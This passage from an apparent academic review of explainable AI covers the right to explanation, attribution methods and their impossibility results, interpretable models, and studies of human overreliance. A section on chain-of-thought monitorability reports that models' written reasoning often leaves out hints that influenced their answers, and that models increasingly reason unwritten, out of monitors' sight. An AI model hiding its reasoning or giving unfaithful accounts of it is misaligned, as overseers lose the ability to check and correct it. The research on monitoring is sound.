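Human decision-makers can be opaque too. A bank manager may refuse a loan because of a vague impression and then think of a respectable reason. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe critics, including Zerilli and colleagues, who worry that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that there is no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for other decisions in similar policy areas.

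Taylor raises the same issue as one of three problems with the proposed right. Taking that right seriously would mean examining banks, hospitals, schools and government offices far more closely than anyone ever examined bank managers or actuaries. Taylor accepts that difficulty alone does not rule out a right, but thinks the case for this one would have to be very strong to justify such an overhaul.

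The right Vredenburgh defends avoids the charge of inconsistency because it applies to human bureaucracies, like those Kafka wrote about, as well as to algorithms. She points out that institutions already have to give explanations in several areas. American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and under official guidance in the United Kingdom, employers should set clear rules of conduct and record their reasons for disciplining someone. These examples suggest that explaining decisions is feasible, at least at the level of general rules. They do not show that every institution could feasibly explain every decision in detail, and Vredenburgh does not ask for that.

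Taylor's other two problems concern whether the explanations exist. It may be impossible to identify what made the difference to a complex model's output. And people often want to know the reasons for a decision, but an algorithm has no reasons of its own. Taylor compares asking an algorithm for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

The comparison fits the algorithm, but a company chose to use it and presumably had reasons for doing so. Taylor answers this objection by saying that companies often keep those reasons secret too. But secrecy is a weak argument against a right meant to make companies disclose their reasons. It only means that outsiders need another way to judge a company until it discloses them.

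Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whether or not anyone can explain how it happens. This is a good way to detect harm to a group, and it can be combined with explanations. In American employment law, for example, a suspicious pattern can oblige an employer to justify its hiring methods. Under one rule of thumb, a pattern is suspicious if a group is hired at less than about 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hired 50 of 100 male applicants but only 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate would be 70 percent of the men's, and the employer might have to explain why.

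Good overall outcomes and the certificates that Afroogh and colleagues propose are less help to a person whom the system has treated wrongly. Huang and Grote object that Taylor's proposal, like those of several other critics, leaves out individuals' agency. Taylor acknowledges that it is still unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's autonomy.

### Can laypeople use what they are given?

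According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. Like Afroogh and colleagues, Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that the models are safe. Even a simple explanation may not help someone who does not know what to look for. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient who sees a doctor about an unexplained headache. The patient knows more about their own life than the doctor does, but does not know which parts of it could have caused the pain.

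This is a serious objection to giving people an explanation without help in using it, but it does not show that they have no right to one. Most defendants do not understand criminal law, but courts still tell them the charge and allow them a lawyer. Vredenburgh likewise proposes free experts and advocates, similar to caseworkers in a welfare system. These advisers would also see many cases, so they could notice patterns that no single applicant could. Someone like Behm might learn from an adviser that other people with the same diagnosis had received the same result.

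Advisers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense the right can justify. They also warn that people can use knowledge of a model to manipulate its decisions, and that privileged people are often better placed to do so. Free advice might reduce that advantage, but probably would not remove it. As Vredenburgh acknowledges, an adviser can do little with an explanation if there is no appeals process.

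In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries that explanations can increase an institution's power over the people who receive them. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to change if they want to keep their child, such as moving house or getting treatment for a mental illness. The parents would know how to keep their child, but they would have little choice about following the advice and no way to question whether it made sense. Pamuk would prefer governments to justify the whole system to the public, in terms ordinary people can understand and by standards set through politics. Citizens could then challenge the rules together, although a parent with a mistake in her file would still need an answer about her own case.

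### How far the right extends

Some critics think that institutions owe people only accurate decisions. As *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes this view, a hospital may use an unexplained system to set chemotherapy doses if the system is reliable enough. The reasoning resembles a common defence of criminal trials, that a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

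Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, because the people using it may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. He concludes that institutions should be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the AI that contributed to it. For example, a radiologist could let an opaque system choose which scans to examine first, then explain each diagnosis from the scan itself. This would not work if the radiologist merely approved the system's diagnoses, so Buijsman advises against uses of AI that reduce people to checking its output. These situations are difficult to tell apart from outside, because an official who simply followed a score can still invent reasons for the decision.

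Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to show that these cases are rare, because such mistakes normally go unnoticed when nobody has to give an explanation. Rights also often protect people against uncommon events. People have a right to a defence, for example, even though most will never face a false criminal charge.

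The objections do defeat the case for a right to have every automated output explained, but institutions that people cannot avoid still have a narrower duty. When such an institution makes a decision that could do someone serious harm, it should tell them the rules it applied and the reasons for those rules, and give them access to someone who can help them respond. The duty is the same whether an official or an algorithm made the decision. In OQ's case, it would have required the companies to disclose how the score worked and why the lender relied on it, and to help her check the entries in her file. The people who wrote the rules could supply much of this without any XAI method. The companies would need one if a black-box model had learned its rules from data and they could not say what those rules were.

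## How are explanations made, and are they faithful?

XAI methods report different things, so two correct explanations of the same model can give people different ideas of what happened.

In an invented example, a lender's model scores loan applicants on two things, their income and their payment record. The average score is 620, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 580. One applicant with a low income and several missed payments scores 500 and wants to know why.

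### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

A feature attribution takes the 120 points between the average score and hers and divides them between the two inputs. A popular way to do this comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) turned the idea into a general method for explaining models, called SHAP, in which the inputs are the players.

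The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the expected score is the average, 620. It then adds her inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The expected score is 600 with only her income known, 560 with only her payment record known, and 500 with both. Each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so the method averages it over every order.

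| Order | Expected score | Change from income | Change from payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 620, then 600, then 500 | −20 | −100 |
| Payment record first | 620, then 560, then 500 | −60 | −60 |
| Average | | −40 | −80 |

Income therefore gets −40 and the payment record −80, which add up to the drop of 120. For any number of inputs, the formula for the share of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

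*n* is the number of inputs, so *n*! is the number of possible orders, and π is one of those orders. *P* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in that order. *v* gives the model's expected score when only the inputs in the brackets are known. Twelve inputs have about 479 million possible orders, so software usually samples some of them or uses a mathematical shortcut.

Lundberg and Lee justify the averaging by proving that only Shapley values have three properties: the shares add up to the prediction (measured from the starting point), a missing input gets no share, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares Shapley values with the Saabas method, an earlier technique for models built from decision trees. The Saabas shares also add up correctly, but because the method does not average over all the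 orders, an input can become more important to the model and still get a smaller share.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof makes Shapley values unique only once somebody has chosen the function *v*, and that the choice affects the result. In the example, someone has to decide how to calculate the expected score when the applicant's income is known but her payment record is not. They could fill the gap with the payment records of people picked at random, or use only people with the same income as hers. If people on low incomes tend to have worse records, the second option gives lower expected scores, perhaps 560 with income alone and 540 with the record alone. The same calculation then gives income −50 and the record −70, although the model, the applicant and her score have not changed.

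The second option can give a share to an input that the model does not use, if it is correlated with one that the model does use. An applicant could then read that her income counted against her when the model had never used it. The first option avoids this, but it may run the model on combinations of inputs that hardly exist, such as a very low income with a huge mortgage paid on time.

Attributions also hide how inputs work together. The applicant's income alone lowers the expected score by 20 points, and her payment record alone lowers it by 60. Together they lower it by 120, and the method splits the extra 40 points equally, giving −40 for income and −80 for payment record. Half of the −40 for income arises only because her payment record is also poor, but she cannot see this from the two numbers.

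### Counterfactuals and LIME

The applicant may care less about how the points divide than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation shows her this. To produce one, the lender changes something in her application and runs the model again. Without one of the missed payments, she would have scored 610, above the threshold of 580.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought the technique to wide attention in 2017, describe it as a search for the smallest change that leads to the desired result. Somebody has to define "smallest", because there is no natural way to compare one missed payment with 5,000 euros of income. There are usually several possible answers. A higher income might also have got this applicant past 580, so a lender that mentions only the missed payment has chosen which answer she sees. Some answers are no use to her, since she cannot undo a payment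 she really missed, though she can ask for a correction if the entry is wrong.

A counterfactual is easy to check on the original model, but the applicant learns nothing from it about the rest of the model, or about why a single missed payment should lower the score by 110 points. Even a perfectly accurate counterfactual may therefore not reveal that the decision was wrongful.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple copy of a small part of a model. Researchers used it on the reoffending and traffic-sign models described earlier. The software makes many slightly altered versions of the application, for example with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, and runs the black-box model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and gives the most influence to the versions most like the real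 application. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves near this applicant, and may be quite wrong about anyone else. They also depend on how wide a range around her application the software covers and on which altered versions it happens to generate, so two runs can give different weights.

### Why methods disagree about the same case

Both figures for this applicant are correct, even though her whole payment record has a Shapley value of −80 and removing one missed payment would add 110 points. Her record lowers the expected score by 100 points if her low income is already taken into account and by 60 if it is not, and the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. The counterfactual keeps her income fixed and changes only the record, so it need not match that average.

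LIME might give a third answer. Suppose the model treats all incomes within a few thousand euros of hers alike. Small changes to her income would then have no effect, so LIME would give income a weight of about zero, even though its Shapley value is −40. The results differ because the Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, whereas LIME compares her with people almost exactly like her. A lender therefore has some room to choose the explanation that suits it. If the lender would rather not discuss how it treats people on low incomes, it can use LIME or mention only the missed payment.

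Explanations can also differ between people whose cases are nearly the same. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) includes this instability among its main criticisms of post-hoc methods. Leonelli considers it unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one, and thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. That is fair if the variation comes from the method, as it can with LIME's random samples. But a complex model may treat two similar applicants differently, and then a faithful explanation should differ too.

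It therefore makes little sense to call a method faithful without saying what it is supposed to report. Researchers can test a specific claim. If an attribution ranks the payment record as the most important input, they can change the record and see whether the score moves more than when they change another input. They can also train a model on data with a known rule and check whether the method finds that rule. Someone like OQ, who has the explanation but no access to the model, can't run either test.

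### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution does not by itself show whether changing that feature would help, though people often read attributions as advice. If income has a share of −40, for example, it does not follow that a higher income would help.

Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate score for each input, as a points table does, each input's share depends only on its own part of the sum. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model can behave one way near the applicant and another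 way far from her, as most neural networks can.

The proof relies on that flexibility. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any share for income, such as −40, and any behaviour near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income, some model has both. Its behaviour near the applicant is fixed, but its behaviour towards people with very different incomes can be adjusted until the share is −40. The same construction works for a model in which a higher income *lowers* her score. Both models give her the same attribution, so she cannot tell from it which one scored her, even though the two would require opposite advice.

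The result describes a trade-off between two error rates for a rule that uses attributions alone to decide whether more income would help or hurt. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise harmful cases at least 70 percent of the time, it cannot also be guaranteed to recognise helpful ones more than 30 percent of the time. Tossing a weighted coin and ignoring the attributions could do as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, because a theorem about every possible model might not matter much for the models people train. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and picked 20 examples to explain. They moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, observed how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling which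 direction would raise the output and whether an input mattered at all. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as random guessing.

The practical consequences can be serious. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that some entry requirements for patients had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion might be true, but the Shapley values cannot establish it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead, by changing the input many times and observing how the output changes. This is much the same as collecting counterfactuals, so the theorem undermines attributions as a guide to action far more than it undermines explanation in general. It also does not show that SHAP miscalculates anything.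 Shapley values are correct, but they measure something applicants seldom ask about.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs tend to rise and fall together, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same when engineers retrain it, and avoid ties. Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. These inputs carry much of the same information, so a model can rely on either and predict equally well. Which one it relies on may depend on the random numbers used in training. If engineers retrain the model 20 times on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a fixed ranking would be wrong about some of the 20 models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues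 found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

One proposal is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report a tie where the data don't show which of two inputs matters more. This works well for a researcher who wants to know which factors matter in general. It is less suitable for an applicant refused a loan, because a single model scored her, and the average describes models that did not all treat her the same way. An attribution for the lender's model could be faithful to that model, but she might still want to know that a different random number could have produced a different main reason for refusing her.

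### Using interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions people should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead build models they can read. An explanation that matches the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and someone reading an explanation of their own case does not know whether it is one of the wrong ones. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the model itself.

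Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful data, there is often little or no difference in accuracy between readable and unreadable models. This contradicts the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, which DARPA's managers also assumed. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Using data from Florida, Rudin's team produced a model that is about as accurate and can be written in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The secrecy of COMPAS makes it hard to explain, and also means that a typing error in one of so many entries can affect someone's freedom without anybody noticing.

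A readable model can still be unfair. This one treats young men more harshly than young women, but because people can see that it does, a judge or a legislature can decide whether to allow it. No post-hoc method would make the rule as clear. Rudin's argument is therefore convincing for credit scoring, parole and similar decisions, where an organisation that insists on a black box ought to show that it gains something by using one. SCHUFA's new score suggests that even a large commercial agency can manage without a black box.

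The argument is harder to apply to photographs, speech and ordinary writing. No short list of rules will recognise a tumour from millions of pixels. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, which makes some of the process visible, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Leonelli thinks language models have no interpretable alternative, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree.

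Leonelli proposes having the language model read the documents and a separate system make the decision. For a welfare application, the language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram that links related facts and assigns a probability to each link, would then determine whether the person qualifies. Experts would draw the diagram in advance, so an applicant could object to a particular link. If the extracted facts were inconsistent, the system would have the language model check the documents again.

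This design is a sensible way to reduce how much of a decision depends on a black box, but it does not eliminate that dependence. If the language model extracts a plausible but wrong income from a payslip, the rest of the system will use the wrong figure, even if its reasoning is correct. Leonelli acknowledges that translating between ordinary language and the diagram remains unsolved. The design would help most if the applicant could see and correct the extracted facts before the decision.

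### Language models' explanations of themselves

Asking a language model for its reasons seems like an easier solution, but the reasons it gives need not match the calculation that produced its earlier answer. The model generates them as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and they will probably be fluent and sensible whether or not they match.

Training and instructions can also change which reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026), researchers further trained one version of each of three models on moral rules of thumb, taken partly from Reddit forums, and another version on cynical reversals of those rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers that its user is hiding something like an addiction from a partner, and must decide whether to reveal it. The original models mostly justified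 their choices by citing safety and openness, while those trained on the reversed rules gave self-interested reasons, such as avoiding bad consequences. Changing the instructions could override either tendency.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues argue that such reasons are useful evidence even if the model made them up afterwards, because people judge an account by what it contains. The reasons helped the researchers trace behaviour to the training data. But the forum in Bovens's definition can also question whether an account is true, and it would need other evidence to do that.

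Reasoning models, which write out their working (often called a chain of thought) before they answer, seemed more promising. The model uses its earlier steps as input when it writes later ones, so the text can be part of how it reaches the answer rather than just an explanation written afterwards. But the text may not include everything that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were suspicious, such as a note that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably changed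 the answer, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The test covered only one kind of influence, on questions that a model could often answer without much working, and both models are now well out of date. A model may have to write down its steps to solve a hard problem, and the text is then likely to contain more of what matters. But the result shows that a reader cannot assume detailed reasoning is complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether it contains every step needed to reach the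 answer. Reasoning could have both and still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in another way.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that if developers reward a model's written reasoning for looking good, it may become a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Rewarding only the final answers might not prevent this, because the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answer. But in March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, which would make it hard for them to hide something in it.

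The outlook had worsened by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. Neither ability proves that a particular piece of reasoning is false, and OpenAI calls them imperfect measures. But it expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

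The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from its tests of models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Few decisions about a loan or a benefit claim need that much reasoning, so a model with this ability could make them without writing any down, and any reasoning it does show may have had little to do with the result.

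Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they or other researchers had made less useful, for example by compressing it, and the reasoning improved in all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an answer without having led to it. If a model always gave the same false excuse before refusing a certain kind of applicant, a reader could learn to predict the refusal from the excuse.

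### Reading a network's internals

Another approach is to examine the calculations inside a model rather than what it writes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that one part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. They could not have found this mismatch by reading the model's text alone. But the technique gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take hours of work.

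Simpler tools are already useful. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a network's internal activity. Bakker and Anwar found that their extra training helped probes, as well as people or programs reading the text, to predict when a model was about to give an unsafe response. A developer could use that prediction to stop the response, but it would not tell a refused applicant which facts about her led to the refusal, or whether they should have. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them, so developers are also worse off if that reasoning becomes less informative. Even a complete trace of a decision would describe it in terms of the network's internal features, so somebody would have to translate it for the applicant,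 who could not check the translation.

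## Do explanations help users judge when to rely on AI?

Many organisations that use AI for important decisions leave the final decision to a person. A loan officer can overrule the score, and a doctor can ignore the sepsis warning. If the person follows wrong advice, they may well get the blame, because catching such errors was their job. Giving them an explanation to check makes that fair only if it helps them tell good advice from bad.

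Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. A doctor who treats a patient for sepsis because of a false warning has relied on the software too much, and one who dismisses a true warning has relied on it too little. The aim is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Trust is an attitude and does not always match reliance. For example, a nurse may distrust a system but follow it because the hospital's rules require it.

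More trust in an AI system is not always better. If a system is right 75 percent of the time, a user who always follows it will be too, and the decisions would be the same without the user. Users improve on the system only if they reject its advice mainly when it is wrong. Their trust therefore needs to be warranted, meaning that it matches the system's reliability on the case in front of them. According to *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), professionals such as doctors and social workers often either rely on AI too much or refuse to use it.

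### How much explanations add to AI advice

The best overall evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between possible answers, and the researchers knew which was correct. Haag compared people who received an AI's prediction with an explanation to people who worked alone (4,589 participants) and to people who received AI advice without an explanation (7,706 participants).

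Each effect size in the table is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical variation between individuals. Zero means no difference, and 0.5 is a moderate effect.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
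| The same, leaving out studies with a high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with advice and an explanation did better than about 70 percent of people working alone. An effect of 0.09 means that the same person did better than only about 54 percent of people who had the advice without an explanation. Haag concludes that most of the improvement comes from the AI's advice itself.

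Even 0.09 may be too high, because the weakest studies reported the largest benefits. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on weaknesses such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups. Studies with a high risk averaged 0.28, and those with a low risk averaged 0.05, which is too close to zero to count as evidence of any benefit.

The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, explanations that showed similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average was still only 0.10, which suggests that the small average was not the result of large successes and large failures cancelling out.

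The meta-analysis covers only accuracy on tasks with a definite right answer, so it cannot show whether explanations save time or help people learn. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that people have become better at judging when to rely on the AI, which is the main question here. If an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate by agreeing with it more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

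Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experimental user studies and also found mixed results. In most experiments that measured acceptance, explanations made people more willing to take an AI's advice. Results on task performance conflicted, and only a few experiments tested whether people could spot wrong advice. In one, counterfactuals helped people do so. In another, too much information made it harder for people to notice a model's errors, even if they could predict what the model would do. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, and few took place in real workplaces, so researchers know less about how explanations affect people doing their own jobs.

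### From better understanding to better decisions

An explanation can help people understand a system without changing how much they trust it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to study an algorithm that decided who would get into a master's programme. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered, such as test scores. Four other groups used different explanation tools. Some tools let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, and some had a chart showing how the details added up to the decision.

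Participants then took a twelve-question quiz about the algorithm. The control group averaged between four and five correct answers, while people whose tool had both features averaged about seven and a half. The interactive tools took nearly five minutes longer to use than the static ones. Trust was about the same in all five groups.

Many participants had objections that no explanation of how the algorithm worked could answer. One thought it was probably reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Another wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Understanding a system also need not increase trust in it, since a closer look may reveal good reasons for doubt. The participants were not using the algorithm's advice to make their own decisions, so the experiment does not show whether their better understanding would have helped them catch its errors.

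Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested decisions directly. They had noticed that in earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, the AI did so 87 percent of the time, and people helped by the AI managed 75 percent. Anything that persuaded those people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

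Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer for reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

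On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, so they and the AI corrected some of each other's mistakes. People who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easier to see.

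The same pattern appears with a more recent model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants rejected 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people more accurate overall, but there was no sign that they helped anyone recognise wrong advice.

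Taking all the groups together, the participants' decisions divided up as follows:

| | Participant accepted the advice | Participant rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 54.2% | 20.8% (underreliance) |
| Advice was wrong | 15.3% (overreliance) | 9.7% |

When participants overruled the AI, they were wrong about two times out of three. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9 percent, would have done better by never overruling the AI. Underreliance was a more common mistake than overreliance, which gets more attention.

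### Why people accept a wrong answer with an explanation

People may take an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Reinhard and colleagues relate this to signalling theory, in which people treat parts of an explanation as cues to the system's credibility. Language models may worsen the problem because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answers were wrong.

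Mishra and colleagues found that other reassuring information can have the same effect. They showed some participants separate verdicts on each car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. By design, the AI's overall advice was equally reliable whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement still made people more likely to follow the advice, while disagreement did not make them more careful. Finding agreement reassuring was reasonable, since outside an experiment it often does indicate that advice is reliable. But seeing the separate verdicts made people less likely to catch errors. They rejected 35.8 percent of wrong advice, compared with 41.9 percent for people who did not see the verdicts.

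Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching tasks with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the members of the public 75.5 percent. When the AI's answer came with written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Simkute found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task.

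The other main reason is that checking takes effort. Suppose an AI answers a question about a long document and explains its answer. To check the explanation, the user may have to read the document, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Many users will accept the answer instead. In a sample of comments from Bansal and colleagues' participants, only about 5 percent of those who had seen explanations said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

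### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If so, explanations should help when a task is hard to do alone but the explanation is easy to check. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

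In small mazes, highlighting the AI's path to its suggested exit made no difference to overreliance, because people could easily find the exit themselves. The highlighted path had no clear effect in medium-sized mazes either. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. This benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), because the list was hard work to follow. When they changed the path's colour where it crossed a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong answer. That group was very small, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice if they can see what is wrong with it.

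People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Overreliance is therefore partly a choice, and employers can influence it through how much time they give staff and what they reward them for.

The maze is an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, and if it does, the answer is certainly wrong. A loan officer who reads that income contributed −40 points to a score has no comparable check. Even if the figure describes the model correctly, the officer may still have no way to tell whether the applicant will repay.

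Evidence about the answer, rather than information about the AI, helped people in the maze. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between getting users to consider the evidence themselves and helping them understand the system and its reliability. The first approach looks more promising for catching individual errors. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct answers and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones.

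Explanations of the model can also be useful before anyone relies on it for real cases. Bansal and colleagues mention an interpretable medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who could see this pattern had reason to suspect it was spurious. They needed to find it only once, whereas a doctor on a busy ward would have to notice its effect on a single patient's score.

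Designers can also force users to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which this reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of correct advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses explanations by asking users what they prefer may choose less effective ones.

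### Is it fair to hold the user responsible?

The experiments show that seeing the reasons for an AI's advice does not mean a user could have known the advice was wrong, so an explanation does not by itself satisfy the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. On average, explanations add very little to people's accuracy, and in some experiments they made wrong advice more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues worry about this in medicine and other fields that require a human decision-maker for moral or legal reasons, because an explanation may simply soothe experts into agreeing with the computer.

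Whether it is fair to blame a user for missing an error depends partly on whether that user could reasonably have caught it. The doctor with the sepsis warning can use its explanation because she knows which drug she gave the patient. If she also has time to think and is free to disregard the warning, it is fair to expect her to question it. A loan officer can do little with an explanation that lists weights when each application gets three minutes and a manager discourages overruling the score, so it is much less fair to blame the officer.

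One argument for still holding users responsible is that it may make them more careful. The maze experiment with bonuses gives this some support, since people checked more when a correct answer was worth more to them. But those participants had a realistic way to check. Where users have none, the threat of blame may only lead them to reject more advice, including good advice. In the car experiment, rejecting advice was usually a mistake. A person who follows a generally reliable system has not been careless just because it is wrong once.

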